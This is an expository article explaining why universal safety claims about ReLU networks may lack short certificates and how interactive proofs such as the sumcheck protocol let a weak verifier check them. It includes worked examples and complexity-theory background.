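# Interactive proofs for universal safety claims about neural networks

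## What is a short safety certificate, and why might a network have none?

In an interactive proof, a weak but trusted verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover, and accepts a claim only if the prover's answers pass its tests. Computer scientists introduced the idea in the 1980s, and around 1990 they proved that a verifier can check even claims that have no known short written proof. Claims that a neural network is safe often have no known short proof.

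A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, into another, such as a score for each thing the image might show. Training sets the network's internal numbers, called weights, but in a large network nobody can tell how it will behave just by reading them. Engineers can run tests, but each test covers only one input. For a network used in an aircraft or a diagnostic tool, they would like an assurance that covers all inputs, which researchers in formal verification try to provide.

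The work starts from a specification, a formal statement of which inputs are allowed and which outputs count as violations. With $f$ for the network, $X$ for the set of allowed inputs and $\psi$ for the condition on outputs, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write the claim as

$$\forall x \in X:\ \psi(f(x)).$$

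The safety claim is that the network's output satisfies the specification for every allowed input $x$. This is a universal claim, and an allowed input that makes it false is called a violation, or counterexample.

Researchers study local robustness more than any other property. Its specification requires the network to assign the same class to a correctly classified image $x_0$ and to every image whose pixels each differ from those of $x_0$ by at most a small number $\varepsilon$. Even a small grey image of 28 by 28 pixels has about $10^{374}$ neighbours if each pixel may stay as it is or move one level up or down, so no computer can try them all. For control systems such as ACAS Xu, which helps aircraft avoid collisions, the specification concerns physical quantities instead of pixels.

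### Why failure is easier to prove than safety

Someone who finds an input that violates the claim only has to share that input to prove the claim false. The recipient confirms that the input is allowed, runs the network on it once, and checks that the output violates the claim. This check is the same whether the input was found through months of computation or by a lucky guess.

If the claim is true, no single input can prove it. A table of every allowed input and its output would, but it would be too long to write down or read. In practice, verification programs search for a violation and report the claim as proved once they have ruled out every possibility. Someone who does not trust the program, or the computer it ran on, needs a record of that search, which may be enormous.

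Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, has names for the two sides of this asymmetry. It defines "short" and "quick" as polynomial in the size of the input. A program runs in polynomial time if its running time on inputs of size $n$ grows no faster than $n^k$ for some constant $k$. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some program solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes answers have short, quickly checkable proofs. More exactly, a problem is in NP if there is a polynomial-time checking program $V$ such that the answer for an instance $z$ is yes exactly when $V$ accepts $(z,w)$ for some string $w$ of length polynomial in the size of $z$.

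The string $w$ is a certificate, a fixed document that a deterministic program can check without asking anyone questions. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of asking whether Facebook contains 300 users who are all friends with one another. A list of 300 such users is a certificate that it does, and a program can check the list by looking up all 44,850 pairs. If no such group exists, nobody knows of a comparably short document that would prove it.

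The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. "Is this network free of violations?" is such a problem whenever a violation has a short description. This condition holds in the standard case, a ReLU network whose weights are fractions and whose specification is a set of linear inequalities, even though the inputs are real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. Each unit in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum and passes it through the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)=\max(0,t)$, so the network is linear once we fix the pattern of which units receive a positive sum. Searching for a violation among the inputs that produce a given pattern is therefore a linear program, and a linear program that has a solution has one with only polynomially many digits.

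*A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (Czerner, Esparza and colleagues, 2026) treats an ordinary certificate as a special case of an interactive proof, in which the prover sends one message, the certificate, and the verifier reads it. The paper defines two properties that every interactive proof system must have. Completeness means that if the claim is true, a prover who follows the rules convinces the verifier. Soundness means that if the claim is false, the verifier rejects with high probability, whatever the prover does. In the paper's definition, the chance of wrongly accepting a false claim of length $n$ is at most $2^{-n}$. With an ordinary certificate the chance is zero, because the verifier uses no randomness.

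### How a logic puzzle becomes a robustness claim

In the 2017 paper that introduced the verification program Reluplex, Katz and colleagues proved that finding a violation in a ReLU network is NP-complete. This means the problem is in NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. The proof starts from 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three literals with "or". A literal is a true-or-false variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true.

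A compact version of the translation shows where the difficulty comes from. Give the network one input $x_i$ between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A literal then has the value $x_i$, or $1-x_i$ if it is a negation. For each clause $C$ with literal values $\ell_1,\ell_2,\ell_3$, add a unit

$$g_C(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(1-\ell_1-\ell_2-\ell_3).$$

On inputs of 0 and 1 this unit gives 0 if at least one literal is true and 1 if all three are false. In-between inputs could cheat: with every $x_i=\tfrac12$ all the clause units give 0, whatever the formula. A penalty for in-between values closes the gap, and the output of the whole network is

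$$f(x)=\sum_C g_C(x)+\sum_i \min(x_i,\,1-x_i).$$

Two ReLU units per variable are enough for the penalty, because on this range $\min(x_i,1-x_i)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i-1)$. The specification is that $f(x)>0$ for every allowed input. No term in the sum is negative, so the output is 0 only when every term is 0, which happens exactly when every $x_i$ is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. An input that violates the specification is therefore a satisfying assignment, and the network is safe exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment.

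The network has a single hidden layer, and the claim is an ordinary robustness claim. The allowed inputs are all points within $\varepsilon=\tfrac12$ of the centre $(\tfrac12,\dots,\tfrac12)$, and the network must classify them all as "positive", as it does the centre. The problem is therefore hard even for shallow networks and ordinary specifications.

Finding a violation is NP-complete, so the universal claim that none exists is coNP-complete, and every problem in coNP can be translated into a claim of this form. The literature often blurs this distinction. Vorobyov and Ilyushin, for instance, describe robustness verification itself as NP-complete, though strictly the label applies to the search for a violation. Suppose every true universal claim about a ReLU network had a certificate of polynomial length that one fixed polynomial-time program could check. Then anyone with an unsatisfiable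 formula could translate it into a network and use the network's certificate as a short proof that the formula has no solution. The same would hold for every problem in coNP, so NP and coNP would be equal. If they differ, then for any polynomial-time checking program and any polynomial bound, there is a safe network whose shortest certificate exceeds the bound.

### Is the question still open?

Most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP differ, but nobody has proved it. AI systems settled so many open problems in 2026 that a statement like this needs a date. Go Check Yourself's *Complexity theory and proof complexity* (2026), a page that tracks open problems, listed the question as open on 5 December, in the usual form, which Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow gave it in 1979. A proof that NP and coNP differ would also prove that P and NP differ. This is because swapping the yes and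 no answers to a problem in P gives another problem in P, so if P equalled NP, then NP would equal coNP. But P and NP could differ while every true universal claim still had a short certificate. Fortnow, writing on 3 December in Computational Complexity, the blog he shares with Bill Gasarch, still counted P versus NP as open and called it the biggest open problem in mathematics.

Experts disagree about how long this will last. Fortnow expects no proof that P and NP differ in his lifetime, "by man or machine". Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote on 25 November that he felt for the first time that such a proof "is not far". He had been moved by a run of results, including proofs by OpenAI and Anthropic that VP and VNP differ. VP and VNP are algebraic relatives of P and NP, for circuits that add and multiply numbers instead of handling true and false. Quanta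 Magazine's *Transformation* reported that many experts had seen separating VP from VNP as a prerequisite for settling P versus NP.

A proof that VP ≠ VNP would not by itself show that P ≠ NP. In *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow points out that algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary ones. Deciding whether even a simple logical formula is satisfiable is NP-complete, while a randomised program can quickly decide whether a VP circuit computes anything other than zero. Even a proof that P ≠ NP, which will arrive soon if Aaronson is right, would not settle whether short certificates exist.

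A different result, from October, does change what one can say about their length. The exponential time hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$ on formulas with $n$ variables, for some constant $c>0$. OpenAI refuted it. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm decides formulas with $n$ variables, $m$ clauses and a fixed number of literals per clause in time

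$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\,2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

Anthropic published its own refutation in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both algorithms also count the satisfying assignments, and both have computer-checked proofs in Lean.

The step-by-step record of a deterministic algorithm is a certificate, since a checker can replay it. Every unsatisfiable 3-SAT formula therefore has a certificate of less than exponential length in the number of variables. In an article that appeared in May, Czerner and colleagues wrote that certificates of unsatisfiability are exponentially long in the worst case unless NP equals coNP. Since October, it is safer to say that 3-SAT certificates are longer than any polynomial in the worst case unless NP equals coNP.

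The algorithm makes no practical difference to solving actual formulas. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, using the original paper's parameters, that even the faster of the algorithm's two versions simply tries all assignments on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. This includes every input that fits into any computer's memory. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method behind today's practical solvers.

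### How long certificates get

SAT solvers, programs that decide whether formulas are satisfiable, have produced certificates for years, so researchers have experience with their size. A classic format is the resolution proof. Its only rule takes a clause containing $x$ and another containing $\neg x$, and combines all their other literals into a new clause. Any assignment that satisfies the two old clauses also satisfies the new one. So if repeated use of the rule produces the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy, the formula is unsatisfiable. Every unsatisfiable formula has a resolution proof.

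Take the four clauses "$x$ or $y$", "$x$ or $\neg y$", "$\neg x$ or $y$" and "$\neg x$ or $\neg y$". The first pair resolves to $x$, the second pair to $\neg x$, and those two to the empty clause. Three steps are enough. The translation above turns the same formula into a small network with output

$$f(x,y)=|1-x-y|+|x-y|+\min(x,1-x)+\min(y,1-y),$$

which never falls below 1 on the unit square. The three resolution steps thus certify a claim about infinitely many inputs.

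Other formulas are harder to prove unsatisfiable. The pigeonhole formulas describe placing $n+1$ pigeons in $n$ holes with no two in the same hole, which is obviously impossible. For ten holes, the formula has 110 variables and 561 clauses. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the shortest resolution proof of this impossibility grows exponentially with the size of the formula. His bound depends on no conjecture, so the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis does not affect it. However, it applies only to resolution. Proof systems that can count, or that can introduce new variables as abbreviations, have polynomially long proofs for the same formulas. Researchers have found hard formulas for several other formats, but nobody has shown that any formula needs a very long proof in ordinary textbook propositional logic. The belief that no format has short proofs for all unsatisfiable formulas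 therefore rests on long experience and partial results like these.

Long certificates are also a practical problem. Czerner and colleagues report that the largest certificates at recent solver competitions are approaching a terabyte, and that extreme cases have reached hundreds of terabytes. In the best-known example, from 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek asked whether the numbers from 1 to $N$ can be split into two groups so that neither contains a whole Pythagorean triple, three numbers with $a^2+b^2=c^2$. This is possible for $N=7824$, and the certificate is a list of 7,824 bits, about a kilobyte. The certificate that it is impossible for $N=7825$ took up about 200 terabytes.

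Checking such a file takes time proportional to its length, so a long one is no use to a client with a laptop who has sent a formula to a solver on a large server. For this client, Czerner and colleagues propose replacing the file with an exchange of messages, using techniques related to the sumcheck protocol, so that the verifier never has to receive the long proof.

### Worst cases and single networks

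All of the theory so far concerns families of claims that grow without limit, not one given network with one given specification. If the claim about that network is true, it has a shortest certificate in any complete format. That certificate may be three lines long or too large for any disk, and coNP-completeness doesn't guarantee either.

Methods that need little computation settle many particular claims. Interval bound propagation, for example, carries a lower and an upper limit for every unit through the network, layer by layer. If the limits at the output satisfy the specification, they form a certificate hardly longer than the network itself. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, as in a small example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between $-1$ and 1, and let $y_1=x_1+x_2$, $y_2=x_1-x_2$ and $z=y_1+y_2$. Suppose the specification is that $z$ stays below 3. Interval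 propagation puts $y_1$ and $y_2$ between $-2$ and 2, but it doesn't record that they share their inputs, so it shows only that $z$ lies between $-4$ and 4. The related method CROWN keeps track of the inputs and finds that $z=2x_1$, which gives a short proof that $z$ is at most 2.

When the bounds are too loose, a complete verification program splits the problem into cases, such as whether a unit's sum is positive or negative, and bounds each case separately. The record of the search grows with the number of cases, and splitting on 50 units in every combination produces about $10^{15}$ cases. Some specifications need a handful of splits and others need far more than is feasible, and an engineer can't predict which from the network's size alone.

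Ordinary software offers a larger and more encouraging precedent. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a machine-checked proof that the C code of seL4, an operating-system kernel, meets its specification, after fixing bugs that the work exposed. The proof implies that the kernel's C code never overruns a memory buffer, whatever requests other programs send to it, provided that the compiler and the hardware work correctly. This claim is universal, since even if requests were only 100 bytes long, there would be more than $10^{240}$ possible requests, and a proof short enough for a computer to check covers them all. Xavier Leroy's C compiler CompCert has a similar machine-checked proof that, for every program it compiles, the code it produces behaves as the source program prescribes. Both projects took years of expert work, about 20 person-years for seL4.

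These proofs are consistent with the theory, which does not rule out short proofs for particular programs. How far this success extends to neural networks is uncertain. Programmers usually have a reason to think their code does not overrun its memory, and a proof can spell out that reason. But training produces weights that nobody chose for a reason, so a network may satisfy its specification even if no short explanation of why exists.

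A short certificate can exist and still be hard to find. Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller proved in 2019 that, unless P equals NP, no algorithm can find resolution proofs in time polynomial in the length of the formula and its shortest proof. If a verification program runs for a month without an answer, its user cannot tell from that alone whether the network has an undiscovered violation, an undiscovered short certificate, or no short certificate at all.

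## How can a weak verifier check a claim that has no short proof?

Whoever writes a certificate must answer every possible question in advance. In an interactive proof, the verifier picks a few questions at random during the exchange, and the prover answers only those, without knowing beforehand which ones they will be. For most of the 1980s this looked like a small gain. Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992), in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*, recall that theorists expected interactive proofs to reach little further than NP, and expected coNP-complete problems to have none. They proved instead that every problem in coNP has an interactive proof, or coNP ⊆ IP, where IP is the class of problems that have an interactive proof with a polynomial-time verifier.

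A protocol for a single coNP-complete problem is enough, because every problem in coNP can be translated into that problem. The textbook choice is unsatisfiability. The verifier first translates the claim that a network has no violation into the claim that a certain formula has no satisfying assignment. It can do this alone in polynomial time. It then turns the formula into a polynomial, and the claim into the statement that a certain sum is 0. The sum has exponentially many terms, so the verifier needs the prover's help to check it.

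### From logic to arithmetic

Arithmetisation turns a logical formula into a polynomial that agrees with it on inputs of 0 and 1. With 1 for true and 0 for false, as before, "not $a$" becomes $1-a$ and "$a$ and $b$" becomes $ab$. Since "$a$ or $b$" fails only when both parts fail, it becomes $1-(1-a)(1-b)$, which equals $a+b-ab$. Applying these rules throughout a formula with $n$ variables gives a polynomial $g(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ whose value is 1 on every satisfying assignment and 0 on every other assignment. Adding up its values therefore counts the satisfying assignments, and the formula is unsatisfiable exactly when

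$$\sum_{x_1\in\{0,1\}}\cdots\sum_{x_n\in\{0,1\}} g(x_1,\dots,x_n)=0.$$

Anyone who has the formula can compute $g$ at a given point with a few additions and multiplications for each "and", "or" and "not". They don't have to multiply $g$ out, which could produce exponentially many terms. The degree of $g$ is at most the size of the formula (Vasudevan, 2021, *The Power of Interactive Proofs*). The method depends on values of $g$ at points whose coordinates are not all 0 or 1. Setting $x_1$ to 5, for example, makes no sense in logic, but $g$ still has a value there.

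Both parties calculate modulo a prime $p$, keeping only the remainder after division by $p$. Modulo 101, for example, $-20$ is the same as 81. The numbers from 0 to $p-1$ form a finite field $F$, a set in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide by anything except 0. This keeps the numbers short and gives the verifier a finite set to draw from at random. The prime has to be larger than $2^n$, because otherwise a formula with exactly $p$ satisfying assignments would also give a sum of 0. A prime just above $2^n$ is only about $n+1$ binary digits long, so the verifier can still calculate with it quickly.

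Other translations work too. In *Notes on Complexity Theory* (2011), Jonathan Katz (not the Katz of the Reluplex paper) first uses a cruder one that turns "or" into addition. A clause with two true literals then has the value 2, so the sum no longer counts satisfying assignments. The sum is still 0 exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, but it can reach $2^n\cdot 3^m$ for a formula with $m$ clauses, so the prime must be larger.

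### One variable per round

The sumcheck protocol removes the variables one at a time. Suppose the prover claims that the sum is $v_0$, which is 0 for an unsatisfiable formula. It leaves the first variable open, sums over all the others, and sends the result:

$$p_1(X)=\sum_{x_2,\dots,x_n\in\{0,1\}} g(X,x_2,\dots,x_n).$$

This is a polynomial in one variable. If no variable has a power above $d$ in $g$, then $d+1$ coefficients describe it. The verifier checks that $p_1(0)+p_1(1)=v_0$, as it must be if both the claim and the polynomial are right. A dishonest prover could have made up a polynomial to pass this check, so the verifier tests it at a random point $r_1$ of the field. To be right there, $p_1(r_1)$ must equal the sum of $g(r_1,x_2,\dots,x_n)$ over the remaining variables. That is another claim about a sum, with one variable fewer, and the two parties treat it in the same way. Round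 $i$ runs as follows:

1. The prover sends a polynomial $p_i$ in one variable, of degree at most $d$.
2. The verifier rejects unless $p_i(0)+p_i(1)=v_{i-1}$.
3. The verifier draws $r_i$ at random from $F$, sends it to the prover and sets $v_i=p_i(r_i)$.

After $n$ rounds no variable is left. The verifier computes $g(r_1,\dots,r_n)$ from the formula and accepts if the result equals $v_n$.

Only this final evaluation uses the formula. The checks during the rounds compare the prover's messages with one another, so a prover who claims a sum of 0 and sends the zero polynomial every time passes them all. MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) give a small example modulo 7 with the polynomial $x_1+x_2$. After an honest first round and the challenge 5, the prover should send $5+X$ but instead sends $4X$, whose values at 0 and 1 also add up to the required 4. At the next challenge, 3, the prover's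 polynomial gives 5 and the true one gives 1, so the verifier rejects.

The protocol has perfect completeness, meaning that an honest prover of a true claim always succeeds. The prover's polynomial in each round satisfies the check by definition, and its last polynomial is $g(r_1,\dots,r_{n-1},X)$, so the final evaluation also agrees.

The verifier has little work to do. For a formula with 1,000 variables that each occur at most 20 times, $d$ is at most 20, and the prover sends 21,000 numbers of about 1,000 bits each, or 2.6 megabytes in all. With these, the verifier can check a claim about roughly $10^{301}$ assignments. The honest prover has much more work, because computing its messages directly requires evaluating $g$ on exponentially many inputs.

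### A complete run modulo 101

The formula ($x_1$ or $x_2$) and (not $x_1$) and (not $x_2$) has no satisfying assignment, because the last two clauses make both variables false and the first clause then fails. Its polynomial is

$$g(x_1,x_2)=(x_1+x_2-x_1x_2)(1-x_1)(1-x_2),$$

and neither variable has a power above 2. The prover claims that the sum over the four assignments is 0.

In the first round, the prover computes $g(X,0)=X(1-X)$ and $g(X,1)=0$, and sends their sum, $p_1(X)=X(1-X)$. The verifier checks that $p_1(0)+p_1(1)=0$, as claimed, and draws the challenge 5. The new value is $v_1=p_1(5)=5\cdot(-4)=-20\equiv 81 \pmod{101}$.

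The prover must now show that $g(5,0)+g(5,1)=81$. Only one variable is left, so it sends

$$p_2(X)=g(5,X)=(5-4X)(-4)(1-X)=-16X^2+36X-20.$$

The verifier computes $p_2(0)=81$ and $p_2(1)=0$, which add up to 81, and draws the challenge 7. The polynomial gives $-784+252-20=-552$, which is 54 modulo 101. For the final check the verifier goes back to the formula and computes

$$g(5,7)=(5+7-35)(1-5)(1-7)=(-23)(-4)(-6)=-552,$$

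which is again 54, and it accepts. With two variables it could have tried all four assignments faster. But each further variable doubles the number of assignments and adds only one round to the protocol.

### What a false claim runs into

Without its last clause, the formula becomes ($x_1$ or $x_2$) and (not $x_1$). It has one satisfying assignment, with $x_1$ false and $x_2$ true, and its polynomial is $h(x_1,x_2)=(x_1+x_2-x_1x_2)(1-x_1)$. The true first polynomial is

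$$h(X,0)+h(X,1)=X(1-X)+(1-X)=1-X^2.$$

Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, the number of satisfying assignments. If a prover claims that the sum is 0, the verifier would reject this polynomial at once, so the prover must send a different polynomial $p$ of degree at most 2 with $p(0)+p(1)=0$.

A non-zero polynomial of degree $d$ in one variable has at most $d$ roots in a field, because each root $a$ contributes a factor $X-a$. The difference between $p$ and $1-X^2$ is non-zero and has degree at most 2, so the two agree at no more than 2 of the 101 possible challenges. If the prover reuses $X(1-X)$ from the honest run, they agree only at 1. The prover does better with $62X^2+89X+76$, which passes the check because its values at 0 and 1 are 76 and 25, and which agrees with $1-X^2$ at 2 and 3.

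Suppose the challenge is 5 again. The prover's polynomial gives 51, but the true value is $1-25=-24$, or 77. The prover must now defend the false claim that $h(5,0)+h(5,1)=51$. The true second polynomial, $16X-20$, gives a sum of 77 and would fail the check, so the prover must again send a wrong polynomial. It agrees with the true one at no more than two points. After the second challenge $r_2$, the verifier computes $h(5,r_2)$ and rejects unless $r_2$ is one of those points.

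The prover thus has two chances to avoid detection, each with probability at most $2/101$, so the verifier wrongly accepts with probability at most $4/101$, just under 4%. If the first challenge had been 2 or 3, the remaining claim would have been true and the prover could have answered honestly from then on. A prover who could predict the challenges would always arrange this, so the verifier must reveal each challenge only after the prover has sent its polynomial for that round.

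A larger field reduces the risk without adding a round. Each extra bit in the prime halves the bound, which for this formula is about two in a billion with a 31-bit prime and about two in $10^{18}$ with a 61-bit prime. The verifier can also repeat the protocol with fresh challenges and accept only if every run succeeds. With ten runs modulo 101, the probability of accepting a false claim is about $10^{-14}$.

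These probabilities concern the verifier's random numbers, not the network's inputs. An error bound of $10^{-14}$ means that a false claim would have had at most a $10^{-14}$ chance of surviving the verifier's random challenges. It does not mean that one input in $10^{14}$ may violate the specification, because the accepted claim covers every input. Babai, in *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction*, describes this as proof by "overwhelming statistical evidence".

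### Why no prover can do better

Let $g$ have $n$ variables and degree at most $d$ in each. The general bound is $nd/|F|$, where $|F|$ is the number of elements in the field, and the proof is by induction on $n$. Suppose the claimed sum $v$ is wrong.

With one variable, the prover should send $g$ itself. If the claimed sum $v is false and the prover sends $g$, the verifier rejects because $g(0) + g(1) \neq v$. If the prover sends a different polynomial, the final check succeeds only when the challenge is one of the at most $d$ points where that polynomial agrees with $g$, which has probability at most $d/|F|$.

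Now suppose the bound holds for $n-1$ variables, and consider the first round with $n$. If the prover sends the true first polynomial, the verifier rejects, as before. If it sends a different one, the two polynomials agree at the challenge point with probability at most $d/|F|$. If they disagree there, the prover has a false claim about a sum over $n-1$ variables, which the verifier accepts with probability at most $(n-1)d/|F|$. Adding the two bounds shows that the verifier accepts the original false claim with probability at most $nd/|F|$.

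The argument holds for a prover with any computing power and any strategy, as long as it chooses each polynomial before seeing that round's challenge. Vasudevan improves the bound slightly by ending one round early. When only one variable is left, the verifier evaluates $g$ with that variable set to 0 and to 1 and adds the results, which reduces the error to $(n-1)d/|F|$.

This proof is short enough to check by hand, but related ones have contained errors. Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger (2024), in *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol*, list several published proof systems with errors in their analysis or set-up, one of which affected the cryptocurrency Zcash. They proved completeness and soundness for sumcheck in Isabelle, a program that checks every logical step. Their theorem uses the total degree, the largest sum of exponents in any term, while the argument above uses the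 degree in a single variable. The formula in the worked run has total degree 4, so their theorem gives a bound of $8/101$ instead of $4/101$. They note that using the degree in a single variable would give the tighter bound. The theorem covers only the mathematical protocol, so a program that implements it could still contain mistakes.

### How random points expose a single violation

A formula with 50 variables has about $10^{15}$ assignments. If only one of them satisfies the formula, a verifier that tries assignments at random will almost certainly miss that one. Meir's *IP = PSPACE using Error-Correcting Codes* describes this difficulty using truth tables. The truth table of an unsatisfiable formula with $n$ variables is a string of $2^n$ zeros, and a single satisfying assignment changes one of them to a 1. An error-correcting code maps any two different strings to strings that differ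 in many places, and low-degree polynomials are such a code.

For an assignment $a=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$, consider the polynomial

$$e_a(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(a_ix_i+(1-a_i)(1-x_i)\bigr).$$

This polynomial is 1 at $a$ and 0 at every other assignment. Over the whole field, however, it is non-zero at most points, because the product is 0 only if some $x_i$ equals $1-a_i$. For the satisfying assignment in the example above, $x_1=0$ and $x_2=1$, the polynomial is $(1-x_1)x_2$. It is non-zero at only one of the four assignments but at 10,000 of the 10,201 points of the field. With 50 variables and a 61-bit prime, such a polynomial is non-zero at one assignment in $10^{15}$ and zero at only about two field points in $10^{17}$.

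The Schwartz–Zippel lemma extends this from one polynomial to all of them. If a polynomial in $n$ variables is not the zero polynomial and has degree at most $d$ in each variable, then it is 0 at a random point of the field with probability at most $nd/|F|$. For one variable, this is the bound on the number of roots. For more, sort the polynomial by powers of $x_1$:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_{k=0}^{d}x_1^k\,P_k(x_2,\dots,x_n).$$

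At least one $P_k$ is not the zero polynomial. If the lemma holds for $n-1$ variables, this $P_k$ is 0 at a random choice of $x_2,\dots,x_n$ with probability at most $(n-1)d/|F|$. If it is not 0, substituting these values leaves a non-zero polynomial in $x_1$ alone, and a random $x_1$ is a root with probability at most $d/|F|$. These two bounds again add up to $nd/|F|$. The soundness proof for sumcheck needs only the one-variable case, once per round, so it gives the same bound.

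The sum of $e_a$ over all satisfying assignments $a$ is a polynomial $\hat f$ that encodes the whole truth table. It is zero everywhere if the formula is unsatisfiable and non-zero almost everywhere otherwise. A verifier that could compute $\hat f$ at one random point would not need a prover. But $\hat f$ is defined as a sum of exponentially many terms, and nobody knows a fast way to compute it.

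The polynomial $g$ is easy to compute but cannot replace $\hat f$, because the two agree on assignments but may differ at any other point. In the worked run, the formula was unsatisfiable, so $\hat f$ was zero everywhere, yet $g(5,7)$ was 54. In Meir's smaller example, "$x$ and not $x$" becomes the nonzero polynomial $x(1-x)$. The verifier therefore cannot tell from a random value of $g$ alone whether the formula is satisfiable.

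Sumcheck connects the polynomial that the verifier needs with the one it can compute. At any point $r$,

$$\hat f(r)=\sum_{x\in\{0,1\}^n} g(x)\,e_x(r),$$

and this is a sum of the kind that the protocol handles. The verifier draws $r$ at random, and the prover shows that $\hat f(r)=0$. Meir uses this route to coNP ⊆ IP because it makes the role of the code explicit. It also has a practical advantage. The prime no longer needs to exceed $2^n$, since the verifier no longer tests a count that could wrap around to 0. For the formula with 1,000 variables and 20 occurrences of each, a 61-bit prime keeps the total error near $10^{-14}$ and reduces the prover's messages from 2.6 megabytes to about 170 kilobytes.

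### The original proof used matrices

Lund and colleagues proved the theorem using the permanent of a matrix instead of arithmetising a formula. The permanent is defined like the determinant, but with every minus sign changed to a plus. Computers can calculate determinants quickly, but Leslie Valiant had shown in 1979 that computing the permanent of a matrix of zeros and ones is as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a formula.

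Their protocol starts from a claim about the value of an $N\times N$ permanent. Expanding along the first row gives a weighted sum of $N$ permanents of size $N-1$, and the prover states the value of each. If the original claim is false and the stated values are consistent with it, at least one of them is also false. The verifier cannot tell which, so it merges the claims in pairs. For two matrices $C$ and $D$ of size $r$, the permanent of $C+x(D-C)$ is a polynomial in $x$ of degree at most $r$, equal to $\operatorname{per}(C)$ at $x=0$ and $\operatorname{per}(D)$ at $x=1$. The prover sends this polynomial. The verifier checks that it matches the two stated values, picks a random $x$, and keeps only the claim that the polynomial gives the correct permanent at that $x$. If either of the old claims was false, the new one is also false, except with probability at most $r/p$.

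After fewer than $N^2$ merges, a single number remains, which the verifier reads directly. The total error stays below $N^3/p$, where $p$ is a prime between $N!$ and $2N!$, so it is already less than 0.03% for a $10\times10$ matrix.

According to Babai, Noam Nisan announced by e-mail on 27 November 1989 that the permanent had an interactive proof with several provers who could not talk to each other. The version with one prover followed in Chicago on 11 December. Few had expected it, partly because Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser had constructed a black box relative to which coNP has no interactive proofs. The new protocol avoids this obstacle because it uses the problem's algebraic structure and not just its answers. Babai adds that people immediately saw they could apply the method directly to formulas, without using permanents. Lund and colleagues credit that version, now the standard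 one, to Babai and Fortnow and to Adi Shamir.

### From counting to alternating quantifiers

Sumcheck works for any claimed sum, so if the prover starts from $v_0=K$, the same rounds prove that a formula has exactly $K$ satisfying assignments. Seinosuke Toda showed that a program with access to such counts can decide every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, which contains questions of the form "for every $x$ there is a $y$ such that for every $z$ …" with any fixed number of alternations. All these problems therefore have interactive proofs too. The number of rounds probably has to grow with the formula, though. Ravi Boppana, Johan Håstad and Stathis Zachos proved that if a fixed number of rounds were enough for all of coNP, the hierarchy would collapse to one of its lowest levels, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely.

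*IP = PSPACE* (Shamir, 1992) removed the limit on alternations. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One complete problem for PSPACE is deciding whether a formula is true when each of its variables has a "for every" or a "there is" in front of it. An interactive proof for this problem therefore gives one for every problem in PSPACE.

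The quantifiers also have an arithmetic form. "For every $x$" means that the statement holds for $x=0$ and for $x=1$, so it becomes the product of the two values. "There is an $x$" combines the two values by the rule for "or". Take the formula ($x$ or $y$) and (not $x$ or not $y$), which is true when $x$ and $y$ differ. Its polynomial is $(x+y-xy)(1-xy)$, with the value $x$ at $y=0$ and $1-x$ at $y=1$. "There is a $y$" turns it into

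$$1-(1-x)x=1-x+x^2.$$

This is 1 at both $x=0$ and $x=1$, so the product is 1 and the statement "for every $x$ there is a $y$ that differs from it" is true. Swapping the quantifiers means calculating "for every $x$" first, which gives $y(1-y)$. This is 0 at both $y=0$ and $y=1$, so the statement "there is a $y$ that differs from every $x$" is false.

As in sumcheck, the prover can help the verifier remove the quantifiers one by one, but the polynomial's degree can grow too large. Each quantifier multiplies two copies of the polynomial, which can double the power of every variable still in it. Katz calculates that the degree may reach $2^n\cdot 3m$ for a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, and a polynomial-time verifier could not read such a polynomial.

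The remedy is to replace every higher power of a variable with its first power. Since $x^k=x$ when $x$ is 0 or 1, this doesn't change any value that matters to the formula. In the example, $1-x+x^2$ becomes the constant 1. In general, a polynomial $P(x)$ becomes $(1-x)P(0)+xP(1)$, the straight line through its values at 0 and 1.

This replacement changes the values at other points. At $x=5$, the polynomial $1-x+x^2$ is 21 and its replacement is 1. The verifier works with random points, so each reduction needs its own round. The round starts with the claim that the reduced polynomial has the value $v$ at $r$. The prover sends a polynomial $P$, which it claims is the polynomial before the reduction, and the verifier checks that $(1-r)P(0)+rP(1)=v$. The verifier then draws a new random point $r'$ and continues with the claim that the unreduced polynomial has the value $P(r')$ at $r'$. If $v$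 was wrong, the prover had to send a wrong $P$ to pass the check, and a wrong $P$ differs from the correct polynomial at $r'$ with high probability, as in sumcheck.

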